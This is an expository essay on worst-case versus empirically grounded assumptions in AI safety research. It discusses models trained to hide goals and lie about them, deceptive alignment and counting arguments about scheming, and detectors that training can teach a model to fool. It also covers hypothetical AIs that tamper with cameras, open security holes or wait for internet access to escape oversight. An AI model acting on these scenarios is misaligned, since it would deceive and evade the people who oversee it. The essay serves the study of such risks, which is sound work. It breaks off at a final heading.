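# Worst-case and empirically grounded assumptions about future AI systems

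## The two kinds of assumption and the terms they need

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so any method for making them safe rests on assumptions about what they will be like. These assumptions are mainly of two kinds. A worst-case assumption is the requirement that a method work for every system in a stated class, however unlikely. An empirically grounded assumption is a premise about future systems that researchers infer from the observed properties of systems they have trained.

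Suppose a developer asks a newly trained model whether it has a hidden goal, and the model answers no. A lying model would give the same answer, so the developer runs a test that reads the model's internal activity and finds no sign of a lie. Whether the developer can trust that result depends on which kind of assumption they start from. Explaining why requires a few terms.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. Developers set them automatically with gradient descent, a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. Developers choose the training examples and the measure of error but not the resulting computation, so they usually have to study the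 trained network to learn how it works.

While a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and these lists make up the network's internal activity. An internal representation is a pattern in that activity that carries information about something, such as a concept or a fact. An ontology is the set of concepts that a network or a person uses to model the world. People can't interpret the raw numbers directly, so researchers build tools to do it. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one property from the activity, such as whether the model is stating something it represents as false.

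Developers already rely on readings of this general kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model thought it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools have become more urgent, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

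A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. In deceptive alignment, the hardest case to detect, the system behaves well in training and testing but has aims that would lead it to behave differently later. Good behaviour in tests is then no evidence of good aims. Misalignment is more dangerous in a superintelligent system. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

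### Two answers to the developer's question

The best recent evidence for trusting the test comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood that a careful reader could spot from the text. They then tried the probes on lies that no reader could spot, told by eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional seller of computing power. The team asked each model about its real goal and about goals it did not have. Each model denied having any of these goals, but only the denial of its real goal was a lie.

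On the model with the fictional seller, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.7%. (The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 50% is no better than guessing.) The probe scored above 90% on four other models, 81% and 83% on two more, and 63% on one. The model with the fictional seller behaved normally towards users on a free plan, however, and when such a user asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" it has the goal. A developer who reasons from this evidence would trust the probe to a degree, since it worked on most of the models and the next model will be trained in a broadly similar way.

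*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) reaches a much less reassuring answer. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The system's developers add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. Gradient descent could produce a "direct translator", which puts what the system represents into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as the answer.

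The two reporters give the same answers on the training examples, so they have the same error, and the data give no reason to expect one over the other. Their answers differ only if the system later finds a way to tamper with the camera that no human would notice. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues hold that a training strategy must not fail in any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however improbable. They do not argue that the human simulator is the likely result. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they worked, wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the problem is unsolved in the worst case and that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". By that standard, the developer should not yet trust the test, because nobody has an argument that rules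 out the human simulator.

These answers are compatible. A probe can work on most models that anyone has tried and still lack any guarantee for the next one.

### The two claims, stated formally

Here, *f(M)* is the chance that a safety method fails on a system *M*, and ε is the largest chance of failure the developer will accept.

- **Worst-case claim:** *f(M)* is below ε for every system *M* in the class *C*.
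- **Empirical claim:** for a system *M* drawn at random from *D*, the distribution of systems that known training methods produce, the chance that the method fails is below ε.

If a method always fails on one system in ten thousand and always works on the rest, its overall chance of failure is 0.0001, so the empirical claim holds for ε = 0.001. But if the exceptional system belongs to *C*, the worst-case claim is false because *f(M)* = 1 for that system, however rare it is.

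The worst-case claim implies the empirical one if *C* contains everything that training can produce. If a share δ of the systems from *D* lies outside *C*, the guarantee weakens to roughly ε + δ. A proof about *C* is therefore of little use to a developer whose systems mostly fall outside it.

Testing can support the empirical claim. A developer who tries a method on 3,000 independent draws from *D* and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Eight flawless results would rule out only failure rates above about 31%. The results for the eight models in *Telling FIBS* were not flawless, and the models were not independent draws either, since all eight are modified versions of one base model. The worst-case claim needs an argument, because no number of tests is enough unless *C* is small enough to check exhaustively.

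The empirical claim also depends on the situations from which researchers gather their data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes fitted only to contexts in which the model was compliant scored an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every case the wrong way round. Probes fitted to both compliant and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000 at the model's final layer. Anyone who had seen only the failed probes might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

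### How wide the class should be

Most of the dispute between the two camps is about how wide *C* should be. At its widest, *C* contains all possible programs, and no test of internal activity can succeed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows why, using a model that is just a giant lookup table of stored replies. Some of the replies are deceptive, but nothing in the table's inner workings distinguishes them from the others, so a probe has no pattern to learn.

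Nobody expects training to produce such a lookup table. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat it as a toy case and say it is "an empirical question" whether real networks have consistent mechanisms that operate whenever they deceive. They are not especially hopeful that this is true of the cruder kinds of deception, for which they expect a patchwork of separate mechanisms.

One could narrow *C* to systems that machine learning might produce. That class is still huge. As *Foom & Doom 2* points out, it includes learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, and the differences within it matter a great deal for alignment. One could narrow *C* further to networks that gradient descent could find, or to those it finds with any regularity. The worst-case claim would then be close to the empirical one.

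*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several reasons for assuming the worst and gives an argument for going that far. A misaligned system may search for ways to defeat its overseers, but gradient descent does not search for ways to cause harm. If a few of the many networks that training could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are, because a network that nobody trains does no damage.

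Commenters on Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) debated the same point using an analogy. One said that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but that you could reliably win money betting that newly finished bridges will stand, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Another replied that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, which he thought nobody could yet do for AI. The reply seems to me to accept too quickly that what matters is how often designs fail, and to dispute only how often they do.

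Both commenters accept that the bridges people actually build are what matter, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build a sound one.

Narrowing *C* always means making an empirically grounded assumption. A researcher who excludes lookup tables, for example, has to rely on something known about training. Christiano also makes such an assumption when he rules out failures that would require a model too weak to matter. The two camps differ in how many exclusions they allow and how much evidence they require for each.

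### Degrees of caution

One commenter on the same essay proposed a five-step scale, sorted by what it takes to satisfy a researcher that an alignment scheme is good enough:

1. **Naive:** there is a story about how the scheme works.
2. **Typical-case:** after a hard search for ways it could fail, failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case:** after a hard search, the researcher can think of no plausible failure.
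4. **Ordinary paranoia:** the researcher can think of no failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** there is also an explicit argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true.

The commenter placed Christiano at step 3 and asked what "plausible" meant, since a loose standard turns step 3 into step 4 and a strict one turns it into step 2. Christiano replied that plausibility is a spectrum and saw no need for a firm line. A failure story is an account of how a method could produce a badly misaligned system. In his view, researchers can keep removing the most plausible failure story until even the most plausible one left is obviously far-fetched. He saw step 5 as a more distant stopping point and expected experiments to increasingly replace theory on the way there.

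Security mindset is the practice of trusting a system only when there is an argument that it cannot fail, even if no failure has been found. The phrase comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. While his friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

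MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, brought the idea into AI alignment. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the password file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. A programmer with security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can use to check a password but cannot turn back into one. An intruder who reads the file still cannot log in, so the system's safety no longer depends on hiding the file. In the dialogue, ordinary paranoia is the easier half of security thinking, whereas on the commenter's scale it ranks above Christiano's worst-case standard, so the two texts do not use the labels in quite the same way.

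The dialogue also includes a calculation showing why the rarity of bad inputs may offer no protection. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might.

The worst-case claim is about the range of possible AI systems, and a method can violate it even if its failure does little harm. Elsewhere in discussions of AI, "worst case" often refers instead to the worst outcomes for the world, such as human extinction, or to the worst misuse by people, as when Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) discuss safeguards against state-sponsored attackers.

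### Philosophy and Engineering

The two kinds of assumption reflect two broader outlooks, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt named Engineering and Philosophy in 2022. People with the Engineering outlook start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. Those with the Philosophy outlook start from the limit of very advanced systems and take thought experiments seriously even where they would be implausible for current systems. Both groups regard misaligned objectives as a real problem, but the first cites cases like Facebook's recommendation system and the second cites conceptual arguments. Steinhardt, who came from the Engineering side, concluded that most machine-learning researchers underrate Philosophy, and that people with the Philosophy outlook underrate the value of data.

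*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a recent example of the Engineering outlook. In it, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move in 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. Few researchers belong wholly to one side, though. Christiano's worst-case method is about as close to Philosophy as technical work gets, yet he estimated a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that empirical work is all that matters.

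## The different reasons for assuming the worst, and what each supports

Researchers have several unrelated reasons for assuming the worst about future AI systems, and each supports a different conclusion. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six. An opponent may be optimising against you. Most of the possible options may be bad. You may want a solution general enough to work however the facts turn out. Your effort may matter most in worlds that are worse than you expect. Many small risks may add up to a large one. And people's plans are usually too optimistic. Shlegeris wrote the list just after noticing that he had been treating the first two reasons as the same.

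Mary Phuong, who commented on the essay, separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the worlds where they do. An opponent or a space full of bad options is a reason to believe it. Wanting a general solution, or wanting to work where effort matters most, is only a reason to work on those worlds. Someone with either of these motives can still think disaster unlikely, so only someone who claims that things will go badly has to answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

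### An adversary compared with a random draw

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 policies that pass a developer's training is dangerous. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. If training is equally likely to produce any passing policy, one training run has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous one. With 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one produces a dangerous policy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If an adversary picks the policy and knows which ones are dangerous, the risk is 100% on the first run.

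Now suppose the developer adds a test that eliminates nine in ten of the dangerous policies. The test cuts the risk from 100 random draws from 9.5% to about 1%. The risk from a capable adversary stays at 100%, because the adversary can still pick one of the dangerous policies that remain.

Shlegeris thinks AI development involves both a random draw and an opponent, at different stages. He sees gradient descent as closer to the random draw, but if it produces a misaligned model, that model is an opponent from then on. He expects such a model to find a hidden trick that ten smart people checking its proposed actions would miss, even if only a small share of its possible actions would be devastating. He gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the possibility that a model becomes superintelligent during training and uses unknown physics to escape an isolated computer. He instead pictures the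 model waiting for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they will want to do anyway because that is how it earns money.

Calling an action weird doesn't answer the argument from an opponent, because the opponent is looking for weird actions. Shlegeris says that to defeat this argument, you have to show that nothing is selecting for bad actions, that the bad actions don't exist, or that they are too hard to find. The argument from a bad space depends on how common bad policies are among those that training might find. Shlegeris points out that if half of those policies were aligned, the chance of survival would be half. The argument is therefore an empirical claim about what training produces, though its defenders have mostly argued for it without empirical evidence. It doesn't support the demand that a method work for every system in a class.

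In a third case, nobody is hostile but training happens to favour dangerous policies. Suppose that training is *k* times as likely to land on any particular dangerous policy as on any particular safe one. If 1 policy in 1,000 is dangerous, the risk per training run is 0.1% when *k* is 1, about 9% when *k* is 100 and 50% when *k* is 1,000. So the rarity of dangerous policies is reassuring only if we also know roughly what *k* is.

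The 9.5% figure also depends on the runs being independent. Developers reuse data and methods, so their models may well fail together. In the extreme case of 100 identical runs, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, but a failure affects all 100 systems.

### Choosing to work on bad cases

Someone who wants a general solution assumes the worst for convenience, much as a cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. Shlegeris gives an example from relaxed adversarial training, in which developers train a model against descriptions of situations where it would misbehave. Researchers designing such schemes assume that they have no tools for reading a model's internal activity. They expect to have some, but they want a scheme that doesn't rely on them. A scheme that works without the tools should also work with them. Making the pessimistic assumption for this reason doesn't imply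 that it is likely, so evidence that it is unlikely doesn't weaken the argument. Showing that the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve would weaken it, as would evidence that the resulting method is too expensive for anyone to use.

The argument from marginal impact needs some mathematics. Shlegeris suggests treating the chance of success, *p*, as a logistic function of the difference between the progress that researchers have made, *a*, and the difficulty of the problem, *h*:

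*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *h*))

This is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope, the gain in *p* per unit of extra progress, is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.0099 at *p* = 0.01 or *p* = 0.99, about 25 times less. An advance that raises a 50% chance to 52.5% would raise a 1% chance to only 1.1% and a 99% chance to 99.1%.

Optimists expect to be near the top of the curve, so the steep part lies in worlds harder than the one they expect. Take an optimist who gives 80% to an easy world where the chance of success is 99%, and 20% to a hard world where it is 50%. Each unit of progress on the easy world raises the overall chance of success by 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008. Each unit on the hard world raises it by 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, which is about six times as much even though the hard world is only a quarter as likely. Shlegeris thinks this is why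 many researchers who put the chance of disaster well below 50% spend their time on scenarios they consider surprisingly bad.

If the optimist gave the hard world less than about a 4% chance, the easy world would be the better target. The argument also assumes that an hour of work produces the same amount of progress in both worlds, and that other people haven't already done the most useful work in one of them.

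Pessimists reach the opposite conclusion, because they expect to be near the bottom of the curve and the steep part lies in easier worlds. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a sequel to the dialogue about passwords, an investor asks a security expert to help a company that builds trading drones. The investor worries that people could fool the drones into handing over money, but the company's founder dismisses this, saying that of course his team won't program them to do that. The investor pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert replies that improvements multiply the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might multiply the founder's odds by five, which would take the odds against him from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, and both round to a 0.0% chance of success. She would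 gladly work on a project that started at 15%, where the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise the chance of success to 47%.

So marginal impact gives a pessimist a reason to look for ways their view might be too gloomy, and to work on those, rather than to assume the worst.

The argument for working on many small risks relies on the same arithmetic as the 100 training runs. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI system's training data and poisoning the data. He doesn't think this is likely, but he guesses that there are 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be around 9.5%. It would therefore be worth some people's time to work through the list, though no single scenario would warrant the same response as a likely disaster. If each scenario had a chance of one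 in 100,000, the total would be only 0.1%, and most of that time would be better spent on other work.

Shlegeris credits the point about over-optimistic plans to Ryan Greenblatt and says little more about it. It seems to me the weakest of the six reasons for assuming the worst, because it only justifies making an estimate somewhat more pessimistic. How much more depends on the field's record of predictions, which is mixed. Quintin Pope, a researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5% in 2023, notes that experts in learning theory long expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They were wrong, but their pessimism was about whether the technology would work rather than whether people could control it.

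### Whether training is an adversary

Yudkowsky's case for security mindset depends less on malicious attackers than its name suggests. In MIRI's first dialogue, the security expert says her job is hard because something is systematically selecting for particular outcomes, which pushes a system into states its designers never imagined, rather than because attackers are clever. In the terms used above, *k* is large. She expects attempts to outguess that selection to fail, so she would rather remove the assumptions on which safety depends.

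One of her examples concerns companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They assumed replies went nowhere, but someone registered the domain and began to receive them, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company that never sent mail from someone else's domain would have been safe even if no employee was clever enough to foresee this.

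Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI system that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. When someone told him that the system was unlikely to gain power that fast, he answered that nobody should have to guess. The developers could build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. If that mechanism worked, the speed wouldn't matter. More generally, he argues that a system should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something, because its developers would then be relying on the search to find nothing.

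Pope objects that this applies a way of thinking from a field with adversaries to one without them. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer soon stops almost none, because the attackers adapt. If a training method produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat the method, so Pope regards it as very close to a full solution. He grants that users who try to trick chatbots into misbehaving are adversaries and that a misaligned AI would be one too, but a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage the research meant to prevent it. He wants methods that avoid creating hostile systems, and he recognises that Yudkowsky wants this too but thinks it much harder.

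Pope is right about gradient descent, and Shlegeris had made the same point, but this doesn't settle whether a 99% success rate is nearly good enough. Over 100 independent runs, a 1% failure rate gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. That might be tolerable if developers could notice the failure and switch the system off, but they might not be able to if the system were capable and hid its aims.

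Pope's critics accept that the training process is neutral, but they argue that the choice of error measure and training examples largely determines whether the finished system will work against its developers. If most choices lead to a hostile system, developers need a security engineer's suspicious habits when they make those choices, before training starts. Pope replies that getting a system to do what its developers meant, and not just what they specified, is an ordinary research problem on which the field has made enormous progress. For instance, large pretrained models are much better than their predecessors at picking up the intended rule from a few examples.

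*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) supports the critics by imagining a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from its engineers and waits until it can bring itself down all at once. The essay also compares partial monitoring of an AI system to a prison whose guards can see into office block 17 but not block 18, so the prisoners work well in block 17 and dig their tunnel in block 18. This is a good argument against trusting a partial view of a system that is already hostile, but it doesn't show that the system will be hostile.

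A commenter on that essay took a position between the two sides. He wrote that someone trying to stop hostile systems from arising needs great confidence in their detector, but that nothing is working against it yet. A random failure could let a hostile system through, which would be hard to undo, so developers need a detector that very rarely fails when no adversary is present. This seems to me the best account of the situation, except that developers can themselves create the pressure on the detector that an adversary would.

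Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a dangerous model and a detector catches 99% of those, with no false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged model and trains again from scratch, the model that finally passes has about a 0.11% chance of being dangerous. But if the developer instead uses the detector's score as part of the training error, gradient descent will favor any change that lowers the score, and hiding the signs of danger may lower it just as effectively as removing the danger would. The detector's 99% record comes from models that nobody had trained to pass it, so it is little evidence of how well the detector works on a model trained this way.

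### Whether most possible systems are bad

Many people have tried to estimate, by counting, how much of the space of training choices leads to hostile systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. Shlegeris cites this as his example of a claim that most of the space leads to hostile systems.

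The commenters who argued about bridges under *My research methodology* were debating a claim of this type. The exchange began when one objected to Christiano's description of severe misalignment as a strange and extreme failure, arguing that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Christiano reworded the passage but rejected the inference, because people trying to build useful AI need not get the same result as optimising for almost anything. The commenter who brought up bridges added that a reminder that most designs fall down is useful to someone who can't imagine a bridge falling, but that to predict a particular bridge will fall, you have to point to the crack in the pillar.

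Another commenter asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had exact models and a long record of which designs stood. I find this the most telling remark in the exchange, because a new bridge is a safe bet only because engineers learned from earlier collapses. The builders of the first superintelligent systems will have a much shorter record, and it will come from weaker systems.

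The most criticized version of the counting argument appears in Joe Carlsmith's report on "scheming", meaning deceptive alignment as part of a plan to gain power. The argument is that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

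Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody that leads to the false conclusion that training should produce networks that merely memorise their data. A network that generalises beyond its training data has to compute something fairly specific, while one that has only memorised the data can do anything on new inputs, so there are more possible memorisers. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 problems of adding two four-digit numbers learned to add. It did so even though the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those that also get over half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

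Training can produce networks that do well on the training data and badly on everything else, but ordinary training doesn't, even though it passes through a region full of them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did little better than chance on new ones. Their weights were close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5% on new examples.

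Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random distance along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it there, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. A "random" line is therefore undefined until someone specifies how to draw it, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

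One might try to save the principle by applying it only to whatever is fundamental in a system. If an AI had a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it, we could perhaps count the slot's possible contents. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, since a network usually performs better when its developers train all of it together for the task. They also doubt that an explicit goal inside a system would control its behaviour in the way people imagine. In their example, a hospital program generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, the program would find ones that fool the classifier, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than begin blackmailing administrators.

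They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone doesn't justify a figure that low, because defeating an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They do offer a little such evidence. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But networks can learn sharp switches, as the model that promoted a fictional seller only to some of its users did. Researchers had trained that model to do this, so it is still unclear how often such a switch would appear without deliberate training.

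### Weighing the count

Hubinger replied that one should count the ways of implementing functions rather than the functions themselves, and that simple functions have many more implementations than complicated ones. If training worked like writing a program one random bit at a time, a function whose shortest program is *n* bits long would turn up with a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Memorising the 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits. A memorising program must also include answers for the problems it hasn't seen. If those take *b* bits, there are 2ᵇ possible sets of them, but the extra length makes each set 2ᵇ times less likely, so the two factors cancel. All the memorising programs together therefore have a probability of about 2^−14,000. If a program that really adds takes 500 bits, its probability is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is far higher. The parody fails under this method of counting, because the method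 correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

The same calculation changes the argument about goals. Let *s* be the number of bits it takes to specify the machinery of scheming, and *g* the number it takes to specify the goal that the developers intended. Since a schemer can have almost any goal, the number of possible goals cancels out, as the memorisers' answers did. Schemers as a group get about 2^−*s*, and systems with the intended goal get about 2^−*g*, so schemers are favoured only if *s* is smaller than *g*. A commenter on the essay made much the same point, noting that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness".

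On this framing, the number of bad goals doesn't matter, and the dispute is about two quantities that nobody has measured, *s* and *g*. One might expect *s* to be large, because deception takes long-term planning and a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. The commenter replied that any system powerful enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so *s* is small. A 2023 experiment raised in the same discussion gives some reason for hope about *g*. A game-playing system trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to run right and ignore the coin. When the coin was moved in just a couple of percent of training episodes, the system learned to go for the coin, and not to follow any of the many stranger rules that fit the same episodes. However, that system couldn't reason about its own training, so it couldn't have schemed.

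Another problem is that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and structure are fixed, rather than writing a program bit by bit. Hubinger has said that he would be happy to count over the weights themselves, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do it. He now expects to learn more about deceptive alignment from experiments than from theory.

Carlsmith defended a looser version of the counting argument, which he concedes isn't rigorous. Suppose you know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. You should give a good deal of weight to his having eaten Chinese food. If you then learn that he went golfing last week in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, you know that counting failed once, but you still know nothing about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks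 don't memorise shows that training favours some outcomes over others, but not whether it disfavours scheming. This seems right, but it also shows that the argument is weak, since one good piece of evidence about Bob's taste would outweigh the restaurant counts.

Other critics reject counting arguments more bluntly. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens them to the creationist argument that life can't have evolved because so few of the possible proteins work. The comparison is a fair warning against treating a selection process as a random draw. But it can't settle the matter, because natural selection favours proteins that work, and whether training favours the aims that people want is still disputed. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who claim that today's training methods would give future AIs preferences very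 different from human ones. It argues that this claim rests on an analogy with evolution, not on evidence.

The discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety* brought the two sides closer than their slogans suggest. A critic of the post argued that, of all the weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent, only a vanishingly small fraction would make it friendly. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that repeatedly produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a selection process that reliably produces friendliness.

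The author allowed that counting arguments are some evidence, but weaker the further they stray from how developers train these systems. The critic offered numbers he admitted were made up. He gave a random network an astronomically small chance of being friendly, then raised it to about 20% for a network pretrained on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. Almost all of the change in his estimate came from the details of training.

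## How a safety proposal is tested against the worst plausible case

Counting arguments are inconclusive because nobody knows enough about what training favours. Paul Christiano's way of testing safety methods requires less of that knowledge. In *My research methodology*, he notes that most techniques for avoiding severe misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they get bigger. He would prefer a training method that works however those facts turn out, so he looks for one where nobody can tell a plausible story of how it fails.

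### The loop

The procedure alternates between proposing methods and explaining how they could fail:

1. Propose a training method, or a whole family of methods.
2. Tell a story in which it produces a badly misaligned system.
3. Add detail until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story holds, revise the method or find a new one, and start again.
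5. If the story collapses, discard it and look for another. If it collapses only because of a particular claim about the world, state that claim as an assumption and discard any other story that violates it.

A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning it costs much more than ordinary training or produces a much less capable system. Without this rule, a researcher could always pass the test by proposing a method too slow or too weak for anyone to use.

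Christiano's simplest example is an AI that learns from human feedback. It predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. Under some plans, it would gain influence in ways no rater can see, then use that influence to make the cameras show false scenes that look better than any real outcome. To check that this story makes sense, Christiano adds details. The AI might be designing a computing cluster. It could open a security hole by changing some configuration files, recruit an outside attacker with an innocent-looking email, and corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance.

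Christiano thinks this kind of failure is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes it only has to be plausible. He found nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows, so he rejected plain human feedback and went on to more elaborate methods. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he decides that a story is good enough to send him back to step 1. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the method.

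The loop can end well in two ways. A method might become precise enough to program and still survive every attack, in which case someone should build and test it. Or every method might fail for the same underlying reason, which researchers could develop into an argument that alignment is impossible without some further fact about the world. Christiano counts this as a success too, because it would show which empirical assumptions any working method needs.

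### Why the worst case might be easier to study

Christiano accepts that requiring a method to work in every plausible case may make the problem impossible, but he gives three reasons why it could make the research easier. First, thinking of one way a method could fail often takes less time than working out how it would behave in practice, so researchers can get through many ideas quickly. Second, they can use simple or extreme toy cases, since a method that works in every case has to work in those. Third, a method that has survived a very wide range of stories about how it could fail has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

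A commenter objected to the first reason, arguing that accepting a method means ruling out every plausible failure story, which probably requires understanding how the method behaves after all. This is a fair point about the last stage of the work, but the saving comes earlier, when one good story is enough to reject a whole family of methods. At the end, Christiano expects some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a literal proof of safety. Experiments would still have to settle questions that theory leaves open, such as whether the safe method costs 1.01 times as much as the unsafe one or 101 times as much.

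He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, but admitted that this estimate rested on "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns. He was optimistic partly because he had made progress on a project that seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and partly because simple machine learning algorithms that look good on paper often do scale up in practice. He also thought that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often turn out to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists, and that worst-case alignment resembles those problems more than practical alignment does.

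Theoretical computer scientists routinely judge an algorithm by the input on which it does worst. A theorist might start with a vague hard case, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them, explain why the algorithm would run slowly on it, and then look for a repair. Christiano works in much the same way, using stories about the world as his hard cases. The important difference is that a theorist can, if challenged, write down every point and link in the network, while nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Christiano grants that this makes the theorist's intuitions better grounded, but he considers it mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole network either.

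Cryptography is the closer precedent because it also began with loose stories. Early researchers asked how someone might learn something about your secret, and only gradually turned that question into exact definitions. One of these is semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learn nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form. Christiano hopes that "plausible failure story" will get an exact definition in the same way.

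Wei Dai, who has long worked on cryptographic software, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made him. Systems can fail despite their security proofs when the proofs rest on wrong definitions or assumptions. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a given proof doesn't cover, but the people who build systems tend not to care enough to act on them. He guessed that this was true of SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers. He expected that people either already knew of a material weakness in its security proof or that an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. Christiano thus put most of the blame on practice, but a proof still covers only the attacks it considers, and a search for failure stories has the same limitation.

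### The SmartVault

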